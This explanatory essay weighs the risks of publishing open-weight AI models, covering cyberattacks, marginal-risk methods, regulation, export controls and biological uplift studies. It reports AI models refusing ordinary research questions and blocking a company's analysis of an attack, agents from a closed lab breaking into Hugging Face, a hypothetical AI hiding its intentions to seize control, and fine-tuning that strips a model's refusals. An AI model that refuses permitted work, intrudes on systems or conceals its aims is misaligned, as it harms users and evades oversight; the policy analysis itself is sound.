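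Earlier in the year, OpenAI had begun releasing its models' hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders. Since then, Brockman wrote, other companies had published open-weight models that were only a few months behind. He expected the next one, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* identified that model as GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, because Brockman had linked to it, and said that almost nobody else had picked up the warning.

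Brockman advised using the time before attackers caught up. As a demonstration, he asked an OpenAI model to check his personal website, a simple site with few obvious places to attack. The model found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. The post is partly an advertisement for OpenAI's products, but the example shows how a delay can be useful. Defenders who get a capable model first can repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* says defenders have a further advantage because they can let the model read their own code.

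The delay is short. Hedlin cites a July estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute. A company can fix many software flaws in that time. But if defence against an engineered virus takes years, as Amodei expects, a head start of a few months would do little against a pandemic. Protection would require either withholding the relevant models for much longer or defences that don't depend on withholding.

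### Waiting for the first small disaster

Alexander no longer campaigns against openness. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he said he was neutral. He doubted that open-weight AI could last, but preferred to wait for this to become clear.

Alexander's reasoning is mostly about politics. He argues that governments that had resisted preparing for a disaster reacted strongly, or even too strongly, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during Covid. People worried about AI should therefore use their limited influence to push for preventive action only when waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late. An AI trying to take control from humans meets this condition because it would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminals using open models to hack companies don't meet it because, although they might do billions of dollars of damage, Alexander expects governments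 to ban open-weight AI long before the internet collapses.

He applies the same reasoning to biological terrorism. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of such attacks by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI will make these attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects governments to panic at that point and ban everything. He also thinks supporters of open weights have a point about freedom, and that their hope of using AI to defend against attacks deserves a chance.

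Alexander acknowledges a weakness in this argument. Biological terrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no attempted attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If attempts occur at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). Over one year, that is about 37% if attempts average one a year and about 5% if they average three. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm governments.

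I think there are two bigger problems. A ban would stop future releases but not remove the models people had already downloaded, so if one of those could help with a much worse attack, the government would have reacted too late. The first successful attack might also be large. Anthrax doesn't usually spread between people, so the damage depends largely on how much the attacker releases, but a contagious virus could start a pandemic from a single release. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* similarly argues that acting only after misuse may be too late if a model greatly helps with catastrophic attacks and users can remove its safeguards.

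The political forecast had an early test in autumn 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which he saw as the start of real cyber risks from AI. His best guess was that more people and resources were going into repairing the internet, and he took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that "the system" was working. This looks more like a rush to repair software than the panic Alexander predicted, though finding flaws is different from suffering a disaster.

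Governments can study how an attack might happen before one occurs. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October, examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It also makes nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

### Dangers inside the laboratories

Withholding a model's weights does not make the model safe. The agents that carried out the Hugging Face break-in, for example, belonged to a closed laboratory. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a laboratory can endanger the public just by possessing a powerful model or using it internally, because thieves might steal the weights or employees might misuse the model. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues that testing just before public release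 does little to prevent theft.

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. danielms argues that current open-weight models are not capable enough for this and that laboratories behind the frontier lack the computing power. The remedy would be to stop frontier development, which would not require banning open weights. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, but the point about computing power is sound.

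*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* makes the opposite complaint, that nearly all research on keeping AI under control concerns models inside the leading laboratories, although powerful open models are reaching many other users. The two concerns are compatible if open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by months, because a dangerous ability would then appear first inside a laboratory and later in a model that anyone could alter. Alexander finds the delay reassuring, since well-behaved closed models could use those months, about six, to help people prepare. But this works only if the laboratories can control their own models by then, and he says nobody yet knows how.

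### If other developers publish anyway

Withholding a model permanently works only if every developer who can build an equivalent does the same. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) applied this objection to hacking. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren thought the agencies believed that nobody could still limit these abilities to people with good intentions. If they were right, a company that withholds its model denies it to researchers and businesses while attackers use someone else's.

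Brockman's head start partly answers this objection, because even a temporary delay gives defenders time to fix their software. The objection is also weaker when few developers can build the model. In 2019 two students copied GPT-2 with free computing time, but a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. Governments can try to keep the number of capable developers small by controlling chips, as Amodei wants. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work if governments apply them at the right points.

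Controls on the most dangerous models would have to become stricter over time to keep restricting access to the same abilities. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model would have cost about $450,000. If costs keep falling at a similar rate, many more groups will eventually be able to build a model that only a few can build today. An international agreement could slow the spread of such a model, but someone would have to enforce it against a growing number of developers.

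Casper calls powerful open-weight models "inevitable" and wants people to focus on managing their risks. For biological weapons, *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* proposes, as Howard does, guarding the physical steps an attacker still needs, such as ordering synthetic DNA or obtaining controlled materials. These measures work much the same whether the attacker used an open or a closed model. The proposal would still set separate thresholds for API access, commercial use and the release of weights, with stronger checks for weights. A cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory or controlled materials, so defenders have fewer physical steps to guard and depend much more on fixing their software in time.

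## The case for judging each release by the risk it adds

Withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already download one just as good, but it may achieve a great deal if nothing like it exists. Some people therefore judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that posed by existing models and other tools. They don't presume that developers should publish weights or that they should keep them private.

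By January 2025 this was the usual approach. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the dangers of openness should be measured by marginal risk. But people who agree on the measure can still disagree about a release, because their conclusions depend on what they compare it with and on what they do when there is little evidence.

### Six steps and a phishing email

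*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known method for estimating marginal risk, adapted from computer security. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. The method has six steps, which are easiest to follow through an example with invented numbers.

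The analyst first identifies the threat, meaning who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. One example is a lone scammer who sends spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person. Second, the analyst estimates the risk without open-weight models. Suppose the scammer can write 1,000 emails a month by hand. Third, the analyst considers existing defences, such as email filters, which already block phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. If the filters stop 95% of the scammer's emails, 50 arrive, and if 2% of the recipients fall for them, one person loses money each month.

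The analyst then estimates what an open-weight model adds. If it lets the scammer send 10,000 emails of the same quality, 500 arrive and ten people lose money, so the model seems to add nine victims. But the scammer might have used a closed model instead. An email impersonating a supplier looks much like a real one, so the developer might not notice the misuse until the scammer had sent 8,000 emails and cheated eight people. Compared with the closed model, the open-weight model adds only two victims. Kapoor and colleagues allow either comparison, but warn against assuming that a closed model's safeguards work.

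The fifth step is to ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk. If email companies improved their filters to stop 99.5% of the messages, only 50 of the 10,000 would arrive and the number of victims would fall back to one. Improving the filters might burden society much less than giving up the model. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. For example, the filters might do worse when every message is different, and the next model might write more convincing emails.

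Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on dangers from disinformation to biological weapons, and found that six had left steps incomplete. They thought this helped explain why the debate had been so heated, since researchers who seemed to disagree about a danger had often examined different parts of it. When a study is incomplete, nobody has yet shown how much of the risk comes from open weights, but that does not mean the risk is small.

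Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to two dangers. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had other tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but a fine-tuned image model lets someone with no skill make them of a specific person, and it can run on a phone. They thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading, and recommended acting against models tailored to make such images and against the distribution of the images.

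Their judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improved models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability. An assessment of marginal risk can therefore go out of date quickly, and a developer cannot take back weights it has already published.

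Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't settle whether to release a model. It covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of, and it doesn't weigh them against the benefits of release or the drawbacks of withholding. Those drawbacks can be large. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* cites an estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving from closed models to open ones. It also reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a closed model's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's attempt to analyse the attack, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

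### What the NTIA recommended

In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. The department assigned the report to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. In July 2024 the NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the weights of the models then available. It wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to future models.

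The NTIA relied on public comments and existing research, and it used marginal risk as its measure. It found the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently, and it did not conclude that open weights were safe. The report therefore supports those who opposed restrictions in 2024, but it has little bearing on a model with abilities that no model had then.

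President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. Some of the monitoring has continued anyway, for example in CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models.

### How small steps add up

The weakness in OpenAI's reasoning about the last stage of GPT-2's release applies to marginal risk in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable. Suppose each new open-weight model adds 5% to the risk left by the last. After n releases, the risk is

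1.05^n

times what it was at the start. After ten releases it is 1.63 times as high, an increase of about 63%, and the fifteenth release takes it past double. If four developers each published such a model every six months, the first ten would take 15 months.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological weapons, and about as well as models from DeepSeek and Moonshot that people could already download. By that comparison, publishing it added little risk. But the best models on the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so a developer could add almost no risk and still publish a model that scored not far below an expert.

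Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the previous one. They also see a problem with using closed models as the baseline. A company can withdraw a closed model within hours, which lowers the risk. But if another developer has meanwhile published the weights of an equally dangerous model on the grounds that it added no risk, that model remains available.

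A fixed baseline would avoid the compounding. Assessors could compare every model with what people can do without AI, or with the models available on a set date, and put a ceiling on the total increase. With a ceiling of 20%, the first three releases in the example would pass, since 1.05³ is about 1.16. The fourth would fail, since 1.05⁴ is about 1.22, even though it adds the same 5% as the others.

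The drawback is that withholding the fourth model does not remove the first three. If the fourth is hardly better than they are, people lose its benefits and gain little safety. Assessors therefore need both the moving baseline, to judge whether withholding a particular model would help, and the fixed one, to judge whether the total risk has grown too large. If the total is too large, refusing the next release may be less useful than repairing software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

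The moving baseline also fails when developers act at the same time. If two companies each plan to publish a dangerous model, and each expects the other to go ahead, both can honestly say that their own release adds no risk. Somebody would have to assess the two releases together to measure the risk they add.

### Who has to prove what

Tests of new models are often inconclusive, and the decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, places that burden on those who want restrictions. It argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that governments should restrict them only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

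The commentary describes an unspoken agreement among American companies to release models behind the frontier and keep their best ones closed. OpenAI approved the gpt-oss models partly because they were weaker than its closed models, and it released the stronger GPT-5 two days later. Meta cited "novel safety concerns" when it became more selective about open releases. The commentary calls the resulting dependence on a few companies "digital feudalism".

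Vague laws would make this worse, because they are harder on open developers. A company that runs a closed model can comply with a rule about misuse by policing its customers, but a developer that has published its weights can't police the people who use them, and might still be liable for what they do. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues warned in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) that licensing and liability for later harm would probably hurt open developers most. They thought some rules would work better if applied closer to where the harm happens. Opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill vetoed in 2024, raised similar concerns about open developers.

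This is a fair objection to badly written laws. But the rules are harder on open developers partly because those developers have less control over misuse, which affects risk as well as legal position. The commentary also said that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", but that was in August 2025, before Mythos and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The commentary also argues that the size of a risk depends on how confident people are in their estimates, as well as on how likely and how bad the harm is. But low confidence does not make the expected harm small. Suppose publishing a model would bring 1 unit of benefit, and the feared disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. Publishing is then worthwhile only if the chance that it causes the disaster is below 0.1%. If experts think the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the average is about 0.5%,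 five times that limit. If the harm were only 2 units, the limit would be 50%, and the same uncertainty wouldn't matter.

A presumption in favour of release therefore makes sense when the risk is a nuisance, but not when it is a catastrophe. Still, people who want to block a release because they can imagine a catastrophe should at least be able to complete the first of Kapoor and colleagues' steps, which is to name who would do what and how the model would help.

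*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, puts the burden of proof on developers by demanding credible evidence before release. It argues that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. It opposes a single rule for all open-weight models, since some of the ten most downloaded text generators were about 400 times larger than others. The demand for evidence is reasonable for a model with clearly dangerous abilities, but applied too widely, it would require small developers to prove that nobody will ever misuse their work.

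The two sides are closer on practical measures than on principle. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation, share the results with a government institute, and explain their decision in writing. Amodei wanted mandatory testing too, though the commentary would apparently leave the final decision with the developer. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

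### Releasing in tiers

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes how developers can collect some of the missing evidence before they publish the weights. A developer first offers the model through an API, either to trusted partners or to the public, and looks for dangerous abilities. It may then train the model further to make it safer. It publishes the weights only if it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk. This lets the developer watch people use the model it plans to publish while it can still withdraw it, which OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 did not allow.

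The most detailed plan of this kind is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026. Its authors come from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The framework sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after malicious fine-tuning | Publish the weights with documentation and watch for problems |
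| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra precautions | Release in stages, restrict access to approved users, or offer an API while evaluating the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

The developer chooses a zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society could cope. An open-weight model counts as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer can't add protection later. The developer also can't rely on most users being unskilled, because a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once society's defences improve.

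The framework also uses marginal risk. A model more capable than the best closed ones needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks. This partly brings back the moving baseline, because a model with the same dangerous abilities would face lighter checks each year as the frontier advanced. To compensate, the framework sets fixed "red lines" for particular dangers and calls for developers to review whether the cumulative risk warrants a different threshold.

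It leaves out the danger of people losing control of AI because its authors found no substantial evidence that open weights increase that danger more than closed release does.

Z.AI offers GLM-5.3, the model Brockman had warned about, as an example of the approach. It first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access, opened an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that a company can delay an important release and still publish it. But Z.AI decided for itself when the evidence was good enough, and it had a commercial interest in that decision. Another company could publish an equally dangerous model without any of these stages.

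### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these duties compulsory. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. The Act exempts them if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, together with information about the model's design and use. Exempt developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

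The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has such risk. Developers of these models, open or closed, must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties if the changes significantly affect its capabilities or systemic risk.

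The European limit does not depend on what other models can do, so a series of small increases can't move it. But the number of training operations is only a rough guide to danger. A model can exceed the limit without adding risk beyond that of models people can already download, and a smaller model trained specifically for a dangerous task can stay below it. The AI Frontiers commentary objects that such limits create a "regulatory cliff", where a developer's duties suddenly increase.

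Reporting incidents is also difficult for a developer that can't see who is using its model. *Beyond the Binary* says the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges this and encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release and on telling later users about the risks.

### What export controls can reach

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced AI models. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, but not models whose weights were already published. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

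This second exception made the moving baseline part of the law. It made some sense, because nobody needs to smuggle a closed model if a better one is free to download. But a Chinese company could have loosened American controls just by publishing a stronger open model. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

A year later the US government tried to control access to closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available to any foreigner, inside or outside the United States. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), this included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. The article argues that the restriction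 was hard to sustain while people could get similar abilities elsewhere, which is the marginal-risk argument applied to a closed model.

The order could at least take effect, because Anthropic still controlled the models. A government could require developers of open-weight models to check every user before allowing a download, but Just Security points out that this would destroy open access and probably hold back American innovation. It would also do little about misuse by people already in the country. Just Security recommends judging models one by one instead.

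Even if a model is closed, an engineer abroad could get controlled technical information from its answers without having the weights. Controls on weights don't address this problem, and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that officials have paid much less attention to how export law applies to a model's answers than to its weights.

Export controls are most useful before publication. A government can restrict the chips needed to train a model, or stop a company from sending unpublished weights abroad. Neither measure works once a foreign developer has trained a model on its own chips and put the weights online.

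## Does open release bring biological weapons within reach?

Many people who want some models kept closed mainly fear that published weights could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers measure uplift, which is how much better a person can do a harmful task with a model than without it. They can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use safer tasks that need similar knowledge or skills.

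Suppose 5 in 100 novices can complete a laboratory task with help from the internet, and 10 in 100 can when they also have an AI model. The model has doubled their success rate. Without the internet-only group, the researchers would not know how many of the ten might have succeeded anyway.

The risk depends on how many people attempt an attack as well as on uplift. If ten people a year seriously tried to start an epidemic, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, one would succeed about every 1,000 years. A fivefold uplift would make that every 200 years. A model might also persuade more people to try by making an attack look feasible, an effect that experiments with volunteers can't measure.

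### The alarm of 2023

The first widely cited evidence came from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described how three groups of three or four non-scientists spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots, which included GPT-4 and some open models, named four viruses, outlined how scientists obtain them, and pointed to published laboratory protocols.

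Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic viruses widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified them. Their classroom exercise was much too small and informal to support this. Every group had chatbots, so there was no comparison group, and nobody did any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues called it "a qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledged that each of the four viruses it covered was either very hard to make or unlikely to spread widely.

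In October, an overlapping team addressed open weights directly in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 17 people, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to pretend to be bioterrorists who wanted the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because many people now have some immunity to it, and they estimated a roughly 95% chance that it would fail to spread.

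Each participant spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Meta's Llama 2, then the largest open-weight language model. One was Meta's own, and outside developers had fine-tuned the other, for about $200, to stop refusing requests. Meta's version rejected openly malicious questions almost every time, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. No participant got enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. The researchers, who could recognise wrong answers, got all the key information from the altered model in less than an hour.

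Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, no matter how good the models' safeguards were. They wanted developers who publish weights to be liable for any resulting catastrophe, whoever causes it, and to carry insurance against it, with premiums that rise with a model's biological abilities.

The experiment compared an altered model with a safeguarded one, so it is good evidence that people can cheaply remove a model's refusals. But no group tried to find the same information with only a search engine, so the experiment doesn't show whether the altered model helped people more than a search engine would have.

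### The missing comparison

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn made this objection at length soon afterwards. 1a3orn traced the citations about biological weapons in Seger and colleagues' 2023 paper on withholding highly capable models. Several led to the MIT class exercise. Others led to statements by Anthropic, based on data that outsiders couldn't see, or to an essay that called the risks largely speculative.

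The blogger 1a3orn thought that evidence of biological risk from open models had to show both that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. If nearly all the difficulty is in the laboratory work, a model that explains the theory changes little. 1a3orn added that studies designed like those of 2023 could have made web search look dangerous when it was new. The blogger also complained that one charity, Open Philanthropy, had funded much of this research, and that research without a comparison group could only find danger.

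One of Gopal's co-authors conceded that a search-only group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that its results did not show that current open models increased the danger. But the co-author stood by the argument about future models, saying that people use a language model both as a source of facts and as a cheap expert tutor that can explain a protocol and help them work out what went wrong. Anyone who expects such tutors to speed up drug research, the co-author argued, should expect them to help with weapons too. 1a3orn answered that an attacker could ask a closed model most of these questions, because they look just like a student's.

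Others defended Seger and colleagues, who had said in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were too risky. A SecureBio employee pointed out that biosecurity researchers keep some of their most worrying evidence private because it could help an attacker. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws based on secret evidence need to be especially careful with the evidence they publish.

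1a3orn was right that the published studies could not support the claims people made with them. The danger of later models was therefore still unknown, and finding out required running the comparison missing from those studies.

### From written plans to a real laboratory

In early 2024, two organisations reported tests of whether language models help people plan biological attacks more than the internet alone does. RAND, an American research institute, had teams plan attacks, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Those who could use GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was small enough that chance could explain it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review,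 describes the early controlled studies as finding limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with the internet.

These experiments tested whether people could find information and write plans, not whether they could carry out the plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of large language model (LLM) assistance in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus.

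The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The companies' safety filters were off, so the AI group had roughly the help an equally capable open-weight model would give.

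The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four people in the group with models did so, compared with five in the group without. Almost everyone had expected both groups to do much better.

| Share completing the core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
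| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

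People with models did better on most of the smaller measures. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they typically finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one analysis and estimated that models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

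Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the trial team had "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is a fair reading for novices using mid-2025 models. An attacker would face further obstacles, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial. The researchers consulted it about parts of the design, but it had no authority over the design.

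### Why newer models need a new trial

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that some people thought the result confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain only through experience. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet.

To find out, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation whose staff had helped run both 2023 studies, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They closely examined one task in which participants first had to choose the right materials from a list, which takes no manual skill. Of the 60 people who got that far, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly because their requests included the right materials. But many had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their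 final attempt. Another four used the right materials with the wrong method.

Only 29 people therefore began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 completed the task. Their success rate in the hands-on work could have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29), compared with 21% (12 out of 56) on the original count. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. But the models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions much better. At least part of what looked like a lack of skill was a lack of good advice, which better models can supply.

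Models already help much more with computer work than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems that needed no laboratory. According to the review, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they outperformed experts. The ratio could reflect a low starting point, since a rise from 5% to 21% correct would produce it, but it is far larger than any effect Hong and colleagues found in laboratory work.

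The difficulty of laboratory work therefore matters. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest ways of misusing biology need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on attackers being inexperienced. In the trial, more than half of the novices without AI mastered the cell task, which Hong and colleagues had expected inexperienced people to find difficult. But hardly anyone completed all the core tasks, and a real project would require more than those.

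Laboratory trials also take too long to keep up with the models. METR (2026) reports that this trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many written biology tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real-world risks.

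If open-weight models trail closed ones by three to eight months, people could download models about as capable as those in the trial by spring 2026. The trial's result is fairly reassuring about those models, but it can't establish whether the stronger ones that followed bring biological weapons within reach.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

A company about to publish a model can't wait a year for a trial. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could and then compared it with other models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined an attacker with AI expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could do a lot of further training but could not train such a model from scratch.

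The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none. They also trained it on biology problems and improved its ability to search the web. Then they gave the altered model written tests of laboratory knowledge, troubleshooting and attack planning.

On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, though Kimi K2 matched it on one of OpenAI's tests and all three rival open-weight models OpenAI tried did about as well on another. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

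OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group judged an altered version of gpt-oss to be below that level. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

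This was a much better test than checking whether the released version refused harmful requests, because an attacker can fine-tune a model too. But OpenAI did not similarly fine-tune the rival open-weight models, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what those models could do. If OpenAI had fine-tuned them too, the existing danger would have looked greater, and gpt-oss would probably have added less to it.

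The tests also had no novices using the model, so they measured gpt-oss's knowledge and not how much it would help someone. They showed what OpenAI could get the model to do in 2025, but attackers in later years will be able to train the same weights with better methods.

### What developers conclude now

Meta has since reached a similar conclusion about one of its own open-weight models, which is designed for programming. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta judged that releasing the model was unlikely to increase the risk of less skilled people getting medium-impact chemical or biological weapons, or of highly skilled people getting high-impact biological ones. Meta was judging its own product, however, and had not built the model mainly for biology.

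Anthropic has been less confident about its closed models. In February 2026, according to Zhang's thesis on profiling attackers, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It also warned that ruling out the next danger threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". *BioTIER* (2026), a July paper on when models should refuse biology questions, reports that Anthropic thought the later Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. The company did not think the model had crossed the higher threshold of helping experts create new ones.

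These judgements are compatible, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones. But if the lag stays under eight months, people will be able to download a model about as capable as Opus 4.8 by early 2027, if they can't already. Its developer would be unable to monitor it for misuse. Anthropic can monitor Claude, and in September it reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked these chats though no law required it to.

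Such caution also gets in the way of legitimate research. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused an ordinary question about processing clinical samples, while four leading open-weight models answered it. A molecular biologist scored the best answers from two of them at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One question scored by one person can't establish which model is best, but the refusal shows why a biologist might want an open-weight model for harmless work.

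### What would change minds

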